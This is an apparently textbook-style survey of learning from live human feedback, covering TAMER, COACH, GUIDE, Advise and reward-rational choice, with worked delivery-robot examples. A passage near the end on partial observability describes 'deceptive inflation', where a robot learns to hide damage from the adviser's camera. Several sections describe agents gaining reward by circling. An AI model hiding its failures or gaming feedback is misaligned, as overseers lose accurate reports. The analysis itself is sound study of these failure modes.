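This looks like the Q-learning update without the term for future rewards. A TAMER agent has no reason to circle the garden, because at each step it compares only the approval it predicts for each possible next move. The trainer must look ahead instead. If she says "bad" only when the robot falls, TAMER learns nothing about the turn that led to the water.

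Because TAMER stores a model of the trainer's approval, the agent can apply it to similar situations and keep using it after she leaves. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later version, VI-TAMER, that learns long-run values from the predicted approval. The trainer then needs less foresight, but an agent that maximises long-run approval can again gain by repeating a loop of actions. Other researchers have added the predicted approval, $\hat H$, to an ordinary reward function, and Najar and Chetouani note that Knox and Stone alone proposed eight ways of combining the two.

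### Opposite ratings for the same step

TAMER's assumption of a fixed $H$ implies that a trainer rates an action the same way whatever the agent did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with another virtual dog. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The dog had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green cells. Participants read that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and they saw examples of all three behaviours:

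- A bad dog walked straight through the green cells.
- An alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, starting with a step to the left.
- A good dog took the shortest route that avoided green.

Participants then watched three episodes and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The slider started in the middle, at "do nothing", and had labels for praise and treats on one side and for scolding and a mild electric shock on the other. The dog followed a script regardless of the ratings. In the first two episodes, it behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the group, and in the third it behaved alright for every group. All three groups therefore rated the same first step of the third episode after seeing different behavior.

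| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step when it improved on the agent's earlier behavior and to punish it otherwise. Feedback from the group with the bad history differed from that of each of the other two groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ reliably from each other. Earlier studies had found that praise tapers off during training. That could be because trainers get tired, but tiredness doesn't explain why one group praises a step that another group punishes.

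This is good evidence against a fixed $H$, at least in this task. It is weaker evidence that people rate an action by its advantage, meaning its value compared with the agent's current policy. For a dog that always takes the alright route, the first step of that route has an advantage of zero, yet its average rating was −18.3. The advantage should also be lowest for the dog that used to be good, but that dog's average rating was a little higher. Participants may have judged the dog against both its past behavior and a fixed standard of what a dog should do. Some may also have lost patience with a dog that had already ignored their ratings twice.

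The published account doesn't give the number of participants, and the main result comes from a single step on a small grid. Participants also read whether their dog was bad, alright or good, so the description may have influenced them. We can't tell from this how people would rate a real machine over several hours, or whether they would praise it for doing something dangerous a bit more carefully.

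### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built the third reading into an algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an actor-critic method, one part of the agent (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each choice was than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer. After action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, her feedback $f_{t+1}$ changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

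$$\Delta\theta_t = \alpha_t\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\frac{f_{t+1}}{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more probable. Positive feedback moves the parameters in that direction, negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction, and without feedback they stay the same. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for how rarely the agent tries unlikely actions.

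The policy converges to a local optimum, one that no small change would improve, if the feedback satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f_{t+1}] = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - v(s_t)$$

for some function $v$ that doesn't depend on the action. If $v$ is zero, the feedback is the action value. If $v = V^\pi$, it is the advantage. The choice of $v$ makes no difference to the average update, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1:

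$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_\theta(a|s)}\,v(s) = v(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s) = v(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A trainer can therefore be as harsh or as generous as she likes, provided she shifts her feedback for every action in a state by the same amount. For a robot that nearly always crosses the puddle slowly, the advantages of rushing, crossing slowly and going around are about −4, 0 and +2. A harsh trainer who takes 3 points off everything would give −7, −3 and −1. All her feedback is negative, but on average the robot still learns to go around, because that gets the mildest criticism.

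The condition is also demanding because she has to foresee the long-run results of each action and know how the robot usually behaves, which she can only judge by watching. People may be able to meet the second requirement. In the eight-day experiment, Ho and colleagues found that people's estimates of the dog's ability closely followed its actual ability, with an average correlation of 0.93.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer gave feedback by pressing buttons worth +1, +4 or −1. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three that did not require combining earlier lessons. The test was more a demonstration than a fair comparison, because the trainer was a co-author who deliberately reduced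 the praise gradually, a pattern that COACH, unlike TAMER, is designed for.

The same robot showed how praise can make TAMER unlearn something. The trainer taught it to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large number, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it started moving. Suppose its estimates were 8 for staying and 5 for moving. With a learning rate of 0.5, a reward of 1 lowers the estimate for staying to 4.5, which is below the estimate for moving. TAMER treats the small reward as a correction to its high estimate, whereas in COACH any positive reward makes the action more likely.

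### When the middle action changes sign

In the puddle example, crossing slowly has an advantage of $6 - 2 = +4$ for a robot that always rushes and $6 - 8 = -2$ for one that always goes around. Suppose the adviser gives exactly these advantages as feedback and the robot learns in stages.

With TAMER, the robot tries crossing slowly a few times while rushing is still its habit. It receives +4 each time, and its estimate for crossing slowly approaches 4. It then switches to crossing slowly, so the advantage of that action falls to 0 and the adviser stops giving feedback for it. When the robot happens to try going around, she gives $8 - 6 = +2$. The robot now estimates 4 for crossing slowly and at most 2 for going around, so it keeps crossing slowly. TAMER compares the two estimates as if they were on the same scale, although the +4 was praise relative to rushing and the +2 was praise relative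 to crossing slowly.

The robot can escape if new feedback overwrites the old praise. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) gives pseudocode in which TAMER learns only from nonzero feedback, so silence leaves the 4 in place. If the adviser instead used a slider and the robot counted a rating of 0 as feedback, two such ratings with a learning rate of 0.5 would lower the 4 to 1, and the robot would then go around.

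For COACH, suppose the robot has a preference number for each action and chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its number. It currently takes its habitual action 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The learning rate is 0.1.

| Habit | Action tried | Feedback | Change in preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing | crossing slowly | +4 | slow +0.40, rush −0.39 |
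| Crossing slowly | going around | +2 | around +0.20, slow −0.20 |
| Going around | crossing slowly | −2 | slow −0.20, around +0.20 |

Every update moves the robot towards going around, or keeps it doing so. COACH uses each comment once, to adjust the policy that the adviser was judging at the time, so it never weighs the old +4 against the later +2. But this works only if she gradually reduces her praise for crossing slowly. If she kept giving +4 for that out of habit, and +2 for going around, COACH would reinforce the slow crossing, as TAMER did.

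The size of the feedback can matter as well as its sign. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks and taught agents tasks in the video game Minecraft from raw images within 10 to 15 minutes. The trainers could give only −1, 0 or 1. With such feedback, a robot that chose among the three ways past the puddle at random would average 5.3 points, so crossing slowly and going around would both earn +1 and the feedback would not favour either. Once the robot had stopped rushing and chose evenly between the remaining two, the average would be 7, so one would earn +1 and the other −1. Feedback limited to these values can therefore still lead the robot to the best action, but in stages.

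Arumugam and colleagues also had their agent always take its most probable action, although the theory calls for choosing actions at random according to the policy's probabilities. Random choices made the agent's behaviour too hard for trainers to judge, because a trainer who comments on improvement needs to see what she is comparing with.

### Convergence under all three readings

Designers can't be sure in advance which kind of feedback a trainer will give. Shah and colleagues therefore looked for one algorithm that would work with each of three kinds:

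- Reward feedback, $f = R(s,a)$, rates only the immediate result.
- Policy feedback is 1 if the action is the one the trainer wanted and 0 otherwise.
- Advantage feedback is $f = A^\pi(s,a)$.

Their algorithm, episodic COACH or E-COACH, keeps a running total $e$ of the update directions for every action so far in the episode. It applies each piece of feedback to the whole total, discounted by the time elapsed:

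$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\gamma^t e_{t+1} f_{t+1}$$

With reward feedback, each action gets credit for everything that followed it. The average update is then the same as in REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient method, so it also converges to a local optimum or a saddle point (a point where the gradient is zero but which is not an optimum). With advantage feedback, the credit for later steps cancels out on average, because the advantage in any future state is zero when averaged over the agent's own choices. Only the feedback on the action itself remains. For policy feedback, Shah and colleagues argue that an agent that always does what the trainer wants collects $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ and that every deviation loses one of these terms.

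The argument for policy feedback relies on labels continuing indefinitely. If the episode ends at delivery, the labels stop too, and the problem of positive reward cycles returns. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that takes four correct steps and delivers its parcel collects a discounted total of about 3.9. A robot that alternates forever between a step forward, labelled 1, and a step back, labelled 0, collects about 50. Giving 0 for a right action and −1 for a wrong one would remove the incentive to keep cycling.

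The original COACH handles advantage feedback but can end up with a worse policy under the other two kinds, because its update ignores the discount factor. Shah and colleagues give an example in which going left earns 4 now and 10 one step later, while going right earns 10 now and nothing afterwards. Left is better only if $4 + 10\gamma > 10$, or $\gamma > 0.6$. COACH goes left whatever the value of $\gamma$, because it behaves as if $\gamma$ were 1.

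In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH learned well under all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did poorly with reward feedback, as expected, since it relies on the trainer to consider future consequences. It also had difficulty with advantage feedback, but Shah and colleagues note that MacGlashan and colleagues had found it did well with this kind, so the result seems to depend on the task. A program supplied all the feedback and used one kind throughout. A person who switched between labeling actions and commenting on improvement would not meet the assumptions of any of the theorems.

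### Ten minutes with fifty people

Most early studies of live feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often including the researchers. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithm. Each watched an agent learn three games: bowling, finding a treasure in a maze, and catching an opponent in hide-and-seek. For ten minutes per game, they rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse pointer over a scale. A neural network learned to imitate each person's ratings, then rated the agent in that person's place for another ten minutes.

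GUIDE uses the first reading. It adds the rating to the reward from the game, $r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{env}}$, and trains the agent on the sum. In the two maze games, the agent loses 1 point per step and a rating can't exceed 1. It can therefore at best break even by going in circles, while reaching the treasure earns 10 points. In a task without a penalty per step, the agent could gain points by going in circles.

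In the two maze games, GUIDE achieved success rates up to 30% higher than the same learning algorithm without human ratings, and it matched that algorithm's final performance in half the training time. In bowling, the methods performed about equally. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE also beat an updated version of TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. But that comparison is weak evidence about which reading is better, because the TAMER agent learned from the ratings alone while GUIDE also received the game's own reward.

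The trainers differed widely. Before the games, they took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mentally rotating shapes, and those who scored higher tended to train better agents. The tests of mentally rotating shapes and fitting them together were the best predictors. Designers who test a method only on themselves or a few colleagues could easily overestimate how well it works with the general public.

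### Turning drifting ratings into comparisons

Like TAMER, the network that replaces the trainer in GUIDE assumes that a given action always gets the same rating. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) checked this with the data from the same 50 people and found that the same person had sometimes given very different ratings to nearly identical clips at least 100 time steps apart. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal. Inattention could also explain the mismatch, and the clips alone don't show which caused it.

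Ji and Chen solve this by comparing each rating only with others from the same few seconds. They take ten consecutive ratings, which cover 5 seconds, and form all 45 possible pairs. In each pair, the clip with the higher rating counts as preferred, but ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. They then train a reward model on the pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula.

Comparing feedback only within the same time window would correct TAMER's mistake at the puddle. While the robot still rushes, crossing slowly gets +4 and rushing gets 0, so crossing slowly ranks higher. In a later window, going around gets +2 and crossing slowly gets 0, so going around ranks higher. Together, these comparisons put all three actions in the right order without comparing the +4 with the +2. The windows remove drift in the feedback over time, but not differences between places. An adviser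 who comments on improvement may give 0 to a flawless step through a narrow gap, because the robot always does it well, and +1 to a slightly improved turn in an open hall.

Ji and Chen trained agents on these reward models after the human ratings ended, for 15 more minutes in bowling and 50 more in the maze games. With ratings from the 15 people who did best on the cognitive tests, comparisons beat GUIDE in all three games. With ratings from all 50 people, comparisons did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game, so comparing ratings within short windows doesn't make up for careless rating.

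A second version has all 50 reward models vote on each pair of clips and trains on the averaged result. It did best in every game and, in the maze games, beat a reward that experts had designed by hand. But each agent uses ratings from 50 people, which takes more than eight hours of feedback per maze game instead of one person's ten minutes. Ji and Chen recruited no new participants, so how people would react to watching agents trained this way is still untested.

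Researchers have since applied the idea of local comparison to other signals. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats an adviser's takeover of a robot arm as a preference for her action over the one the robot would have taken. Training pulls the policy towards her action and away from the robot's, with a weight that depends on the state. Both actions belong to the same state, so the comparison doesn't depend on how good the robot's situation was or how strict she was feeling. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) decodes a person's reactions from electrical brain activity, instead of asking for deliberate ratings, and uses them as part of the learning signal. The largest weight tried for this part, 0.7, gave the best results, though the best weight probably depends on how reliable the decoder is.

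Tests with real people are still fairly uncommon. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms published between 2012 and 2024 with people other than themselves. In the paper's own study, eight people rated recorded clips. They often gave different ratings to clips that earned about the same reward in the task, which simulated raters never do because their ratings come directly from the reward.

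*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares robots that ask for a good-or-bad rating at regular intervals with robots that wait for people to volunteer one. It examines both the person's effort and the robot's learning. Asking at regular intervals should produce more ratings, which matters because each one carries so little information. It would also make silence easier to interpret, since the person would have had a clear opportunity to respond.

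## Modelling an adviser who can be wrong

When an adviser presses "bad", she may have seen a real mistake, hit the wrong button or misjudged the floor. The delivery robot can't tell which from a single press. To decide how much weight to give each signal, it needs a human model, which is an assumption about how her signals depend on what she wants and knows. The robot can learn even from someone who is often wrong if this model is good, but a bad model can leave it more confident in her mistakes than she is.

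### Labels that are right most of the time

Advise, the method that *Policy Shaping* introduced in 2013, has one of the simplest human models. The adviser labels actions "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with probability $C$, which the method calls her consistency. Let $D$ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is now

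$$\frac{C^D}{C^D + (1-C)^D}$$

Each "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is right by $C/(1-C)$, and each "wrong" label divides them by the same amount. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, the factor is 4, so two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. If she is right 55% of the time, the same two extra labels give a probability of only 0.60. At 50% her labels have no effect, and below that Advise treats "right" as evidence that the action is wrong.

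Only the surplus of "right" labels over "wrong" ones counts, so twelve "right" labels and ten "wrong" ones also give 0.94 when $C = 0.8$. But someone who is right 80% of the time would very rarely contradict herself that often. Her true consistency is probably nearer 0.55, but Advise takes $C$ as given.

When exactly one action is right, labels for the other actions are evidence too. Advise then gives action $a$ a probability proportional to

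$$C^{D_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{b \ne a} D_b}$$

Suppose the adviser has called the short route "wrong" once and the long route "right" once. With $C = 0.8$, the long route again gets 0.94. Advise multiplies each action's probability by the agent's own estimate of the probability that the action is best, then rescales the products to sum to 1, as Plisnier and colleagues later did. If the robot's experience gives the short route 0.9 and the long route 0.1, the products are about 0.053 and 0.094, so the robot takes the long route with probability 0.64. With $C = 0.55$, that probability would be 0.14.

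In Advise, however, the adviser's influence grows with the number of her labels, and no schedule reduces it over time. Even if the robot becomes 99.9% sure that the short route is better, five more labels for the long route than for the short one are enough to balance that.

The researchers tested Advise on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program that supplied labels from a list of correct actions. They scored each method on a scale from 0, for an agent without advice, to 1, for the highest possible reward. When every action received a correct label, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of three methods that convert labels into rewards scored 0.58 and 0.16. When half of the actions received labels and a fifth of the labels were wrong, Advise led in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but trailed in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25). Its lowest score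 in any test was −0.01, while one of the other methods scored −2.87.

Advise had an advantage in these tests because the researchers gave it the true value of $C$. They also tried wrong values when the true one was 0.8. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as one without advice. With an estimate of 1, it learned faster than with the correct value, which is surprising because $C = 1$ makes a single label decisive, even a wrong one. The games were tiny and labels were frequent, which may have limited the damage from errors. The researchers warn that overestimating $C$ can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

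A more serious limitation is that Advise assumes the adviser knows the right action and makes only random errors. As with safety labels, consistent errors do more harm than random ones. If an out-of-date cleaning schedule leads her to call a wet short route "right" every day, then after five labels Advise will compute a probability of 0.999 that the route is right. Advise also assumes that each label refers to the action just taken, so a late label can be applied to the wrong action.

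### Treating a signal as a choice

Right-or-wrong labels are only one of the signals people give. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common way to interpret many others, including signals that people don't intend as advice. The robot treats whatever the adviser does as a choice she made because its consequences seemed good to her. The designers have to specify three things:

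- The choice set $\mathcal{C}$ contains everything she could have done instead.
- The grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour, because the robot can assign a reward to a trip but not to a word or a button press.
- The rationality coefficient $\beta$ says how reliably she picks the better options.

The delivery robot's adviser might have these options:

| Signal | Her options | Behaviour each option stands for |
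|---|---|---|
| Comparison | either of two recorded trips | that trip |
| Stop command | stopping the robot or letting it continue | standing still from then on, or the planned trip |
| Instruction | every instruction the robot understands | an even mixture of the trips that obey it |
| Praise or criticism | "good" or "bad" | what the robot did, or what she expected it to do |
| Push on the robot | every push she could have given | the planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |

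The probability that she chooses option $c$, if the true reward function is $r$, is

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

If an option stands for several possible trips, $r$ is their average reward. With two recorded trips and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

When one option is 4 points better than the other, an adviser with $\beta = 1$ chooses the worse one about 2% of the time, and an adviser with $\beta = 0.1$ does so about 40% of the time. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, her probability of choosing the better option approaches 1. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by supposing that we know only how far her choices fall short of the best option on average. The exponential distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with that average, so it adds the fewest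 assumptions beyond it.

A robot can also interpret instructions better by considering what else the adviser could have said. If she tells it to "keep off the wet floor", it could comply by never leaving its dock. But she could have said "stay there" if she had wanted that, so the robot can infer that she probably wants the parcel delivered by a dry route.

### One stop command

Suppose the robot is about to start on the short route and the adviser says "stop". Stopping is worth 0. Continuing is worth −2 if the floor is wet and 6 if it is dry, counting the expected damage from slips. Before the adviser speaks, the robot assigns equal probability to wet and dry.

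With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities that she would say "stop" are

$$P(\text{stop} \mid \text{wet}) = \frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^{-2}} = 0.881, \qquad P(\text{stop} \mid \text{dry}) = \frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^{6}} = 0.0025$$

Bayes' rule compares them, and because the prior is one half, it cancels:

$$P(\text{wet} \mid \text{stop}) = \frac{0.881}{0.881 + 0.0025} = 0.997$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, she would say "stop" with probability 0.550 on a wet floor and 0.354 on a dry one. Hearing "stop" then raises the probability of a wet floor to only 0.61. Her "stop" can therefore be almost conclusive or barely informative, depending on the value of $\beta$ that the designers chose.

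Stopping the robot therefore has a lasting effect. A conventional emergency stop interrupts one trip, and the robot would set off down the same corridor next time. A robot that treats the command as evidence can also change its estimate of the floor, or of how much the adviser minds a fall, and use the new estimate to plan its next trip.

### The wrong reliability

The harm from a mistaken $\beta$ depends on the decision. Suppose the floor is wet on only one day in four. After a stop command, the robot estimates a 99% chance that the floor is wet if it assumes $\beta = 1$, and a 34% chance if it assumes $\beta = 0.1$. The long route is better only if the short one is worth less than 2 points, so the robot takes the long route if it assumes $\beta = 1$ and the short one if it assumes $\beta = 0.1$.

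| The adviser's true $\beta$ | Result if the robot assumes 1 | Result if the robot assumes 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | long route, worth 2 | short route, worth −1.9 |
| 0.1 | long route, worth 2 | short route, worth 3.3 |

The robot loses 1.3 points on average when it trusts an unreliable adviser too much, and 3.9 when it trusts a reliable one too little. In this example it is safer to overestimate the adviser's reliability, because that error leads only to an unnecessary detour. If she said "go" instead of "stop", the same error could send the robot across a wet floor.

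In 2023 experiments, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating people's rationality could make robots learn much worse reward functions. Estimating $\beta$ from data separately for each type of feedback improved the results. One value seems unlikely to fit every type, since steering a robot through a warehouse is harder than choosing between two videos.

### The wrong set of options

The robot can also be wrong about what the adviser could have done. Suppose she steers it through a puddle by remote control because pallets block the dry corridor. The robot's map doesn't show the pallets, so it assumes that she could have taken an equally short dry path. Before she chooses, it considers it equally likely that she loses 3 points by going through water or gains 3 points (perhaps because water cleans the wheels). With $\beta = 1$, her choice raises the probability that she likes water from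 50% to 95%, even though it is no evidence either way, since the wet path was the only one open to her.

Freedman and colleagues found in 2021 that some mistakes about the choice set neither help nor harm on average, but others can lead a robot to infer the opposite of what it should. A larger $\beta$ makes the problem worse, because the robot then treats the false comparison as more informative.

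The choice set also matters when the adviser has several types of signal available. Suppose the robot knows that the short route is wet but is unsure about the long one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2. If the adviser can only stop the robot or let it continue on the short route, the robot learns nothing about the long route when she says "stop". If she could also have said "go the long way", then "stop" is evidence that the long route is bad. With $\beta = 1$, she would say "stop" with probability 0.12 if the long route were good and 0.79 if it were bad, so hearing "stop" raises the probability that it is bad from 50% to 87%.

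Jeon and colleagues call this kind of decision a meta-choice and propose that robots learn from it. The inference fails if the adviser doesn't know she can redirect the robot. The robot would then stand at the junction because she didn't give a command she had never thought of giving.

### Silence

Advise ignores silence. Loftin and colleagues found in 2014 that trainers follow different strategies, and that for some of them, silence indicates whether an action was right or wrong. Treating all silence as approval, on the grounds that a person who is watching would object to a mistake, could therefore misread some trainers. The group's algorithms estimated what the trainer was teaching while allowing for the trainer's strategy, and learned faster than methods that treated feedback as a number.

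Suppose one adviser mostly praises, and says nothing after 20% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones. Another mostly criticises, and says nothing after 90% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong before the adviser responded, the first adviser's silence lowers the probability that it was right to 18%, while the second's raises it to 82%. A robot that treats all silence as approval would mistake many wrong actions for right ones when learning from the first adviser.

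Silence may also mean that nobody is watching. Suppose that on a rainy day the robot puts the chance of a wet floor at 80%. The short route is worth −0.4, so the robot should take the long one. It approaches the short route anyway, and the adviser doesn't say "stop". With $\beta = 1$, her silence lowers the robot's estimate of the chance of a wet floor to 32%, and the short route appears to be worth 3.4. But if she is on the phone, her silence is no evidence about the floor, and the short route is still worth −0.4.

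A better model would allow for the possibility that she isn't watching. If the robot assumes a 50% chance that she is watching, her silence lowers the probability of a wet floor only to 69%. The short route is then worth 0.5, and the robot takes the long one. It would be better still for the robot to ask her whether she is watching, since 50% is a guess.

### What the adviser did not see

An adviser who pays full attention and chooses sensibly can still mislead the robot if she saw only part of what happened. Lang and colleagues analysed this problem in 2024 for agents that learn from human comparisons. They assumed that a person judges behaviour by what she believes happened, given what she could observe. They identified two ways training can go wrong, which they called deceptive inflation and overjustification.

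In deceptive inflation, the agent learns to make its performance look better than it is. Suppose the adviser has a camera only at the delivery point. The robot slips on the way and causes a dent, which makes the trip worth −14 points instead of 6. If the dent faces the camera, she judges the trip to be worth −14. If the dent happens to face away, she sees a fast delivery and judges it to be worth 6. Her comparisons then imply that turning the dent away is worth 20 points. The robot can learn to hide the dent without any concept of deception, because hiding it scores well.

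Overjustification is the opposite error, in which the agent gives up too much reward to prove that it did well. Suppose the robot arrives undamaged, but she can't see one side of it and thinks there is a 10% chance that it fell. She values the trip at $6 - 0.1 \times 20 = 4$ points. If the robot loses a point by turning round in front of the camera, she can see that it is undamaged and values the trip at 5. Training therefore favours the turn, even though it lowers the trip's true value from 6 to 5.

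More comparisons of the same kind would strengthen both habits. If designers know what she can see and what she assumes about the rest, they can include this in the human model. The robot would then treat her approval as approval of the trip she thought she saw. But Lang and colleagues showed that even then, the correct reward function can remain ambiguous. If no camera ever shows the wet patch, her comparisons may never reveal how much a fall there matters to her. Moving a camera so that she can see the patch could help more than improving the model.

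### Learning how far to trust her

The robot might try to learn $C$ or $\beta$ from the adviser's signals instead of guessing it. *Policy Shaping* leaves this to future work. The problem is hard because unreliable advice about one situation can look exactly like reliable advice about another.

For example, if the floor is wet on a quarter of days, an adviser with $\beta = 0.1$ stops the robot on about 40% of its trips. An adviser with $\beta = 1$ would stop it equally often in a building where the floor was wet on 46% of days. However many stops the robot receives, it can't use them to tell the two advisers apart unless it already knows how often the floor is wet.

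A similar problem arises when a reward function is learned entirely from choices. The formula contains only the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. An adviser with strong preferences who chooses carelessly therefore looks the same as one with weak preferences who chooses carefully.

Some information from outside the signals can settle the matter. The robot could ask the adviser to choose between two dry trips of 4 and 8 steps, which it knows differ by 4 points. Her $\beta$ is near 1 if she chooses the slower trip about 2% of the time, and near 0.1 if she does so about 40% of the time. The result may not carry over to emergencies, though, because people who choose carefully between videos may still panic when they see a puddle. Asking her the same question twice is easier but less useful. It detects random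 errors, but an adviser with an out-of-date schedule will give the same wrong answer both times.

Several advisers can partly check one another. Suppose three people report every morning whether the floor is wet, and nobody ever inspects it. Let $A_{ij}$ be the fraction of days on which advisers $i$ and $j$ agree. If their errors are independent and equally common on wet and dry days, then

$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2C_i - 1)(2C_j - 1)$$

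If the first and second advisers agree on 74% of days, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two that involve the first adviser and dividing by the other gives $(2C_1 - 1)^2 = 0.48 \times 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64$. If she is right more often than not, she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second adviser and 60% for the third.

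The robot can then weigh their reports by the odds, as Advise does with labels. If the first says "wet" and the other two say "dry", the odds are 9 for wet against $4 \times 1.5 = 6$ for dry. If wet and dry were equally likely beforehand, the floor is probably wet (60%), although a majority vote would give "dry".

The method depends on the advisers making independent errors. If all three consult the same out-of-date schedule, they will agree every day and the method will rate them all as perfect. Combining many people's advice is therefore poor at detecting a mistake they all share, although it is good at cancelling out individual carelessness.

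### Opinions that include doubt

The adviser could also say how unsure she is. Dagenais and David (2024) argue in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that a probability isn't enough for this, because a 50% chance that a move is good could mean that she has evidence on both sides or that she knows nothing about it. They use subjective logic, which represents an opinion by four numbers: belief $b$, disbelief $d$, uncertainty $u$ and a base rate $a$. The first three add up to 1, and the opinion corresponds to a probability of $b + au$.

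The example is a grid representing a frozen lake with holes in it. The adviser rates squares from −2 (bad) to +2 (good) before training starts. Few people could state their uncertainty as a number, so the method can calculate it from the adviser's distance to the square. In a four-by-four grid, each step of distance adds one sixth to the uncertainty. A rating of −2 for a hole three steps away therefore has an uncertainty of 0.5. The remaining 0.5 is all disbelief, so $b = 0$ and $d = 0.5$.

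The method then fuses this opinion with the agent's policy. Each of the four moves starts with a probability of 0.25. The fusion formulas look complicated, but the agent's own probabilities enter with no uncertainty, so they reduce to multiplying the odds of a move by

$$\frac{1-d}{1-b}$$

The factor for the hole is 0.5, so the odds of moving into it fall from 1:3 to 1:6, a probability of 0.143. Rescaling the probabilities of the four moves to add up to 1 gives 0.16 for the move into the hole and 0.28 for each of the other moves.

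In the simplified formula, a confident "neither good nor bad" ($b = d = 0.5$) and complete ignorance ($u = 1$) both give a factor of 1, so the agent treats them identically. Subjective logic represents the two as different opinions, but this fusion rule loses the difference. A rating of −2 gives a factor of $u$, so if the adviser has no uncertainty, the factor is 0 and the agent never makes the move.

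*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) uses a lake with 144 squares, a fifth of them holes. Agents trained for 10,000 episodes and received 1 point each time they reached the goal. An agent without advice averaged 698 points over 30 runs. The table gives the averages for agents that received ratings from a program or a person at different levels of uncertainty.

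| Uncertainty | Program: all squares | Program: holes and goal | Person: 10% of squares | Person: 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

A person who rated about 14 well-chosen squares helped nearly as much as a program that rated all 144, at least when the uncertainty was low. At an uncertainty of 0.6 or more, agents with advice no longer did statistically significantly better than the agent without it, although some of their averages were several times higher. Results must have varied greatly from run to run, perhaps because some agents found the goal early and others rarely found it.

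Dagenais and David conclude that advice helps even when it is uncertain. But the human adviser was one of the researchers and could see the whole map, and the researchers set the uncertainty themselves. The experiment therefore shows how much good advice still helps when an agent gives it too little weight. It did not test whether stating doubt protects an agent from bad advice, which is the main reason to state it. Testing that would require advisers who are sometimes wrong and are less certain when they are.

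### Combining different kinds of feedback

An adviser may give several kinds of signal. In the framework of Jeon and colleagues, the robot multiplies the probabilities of all the adviser's choices, with a separate $\beta$ for each kind of signal. This is correct only if the errors in different signals are independent once the reward is known. A person who wrongly believes that the floor is dry will rate, compare and steer according to that belief, so all three kinds of feedback can contain the same mistake.

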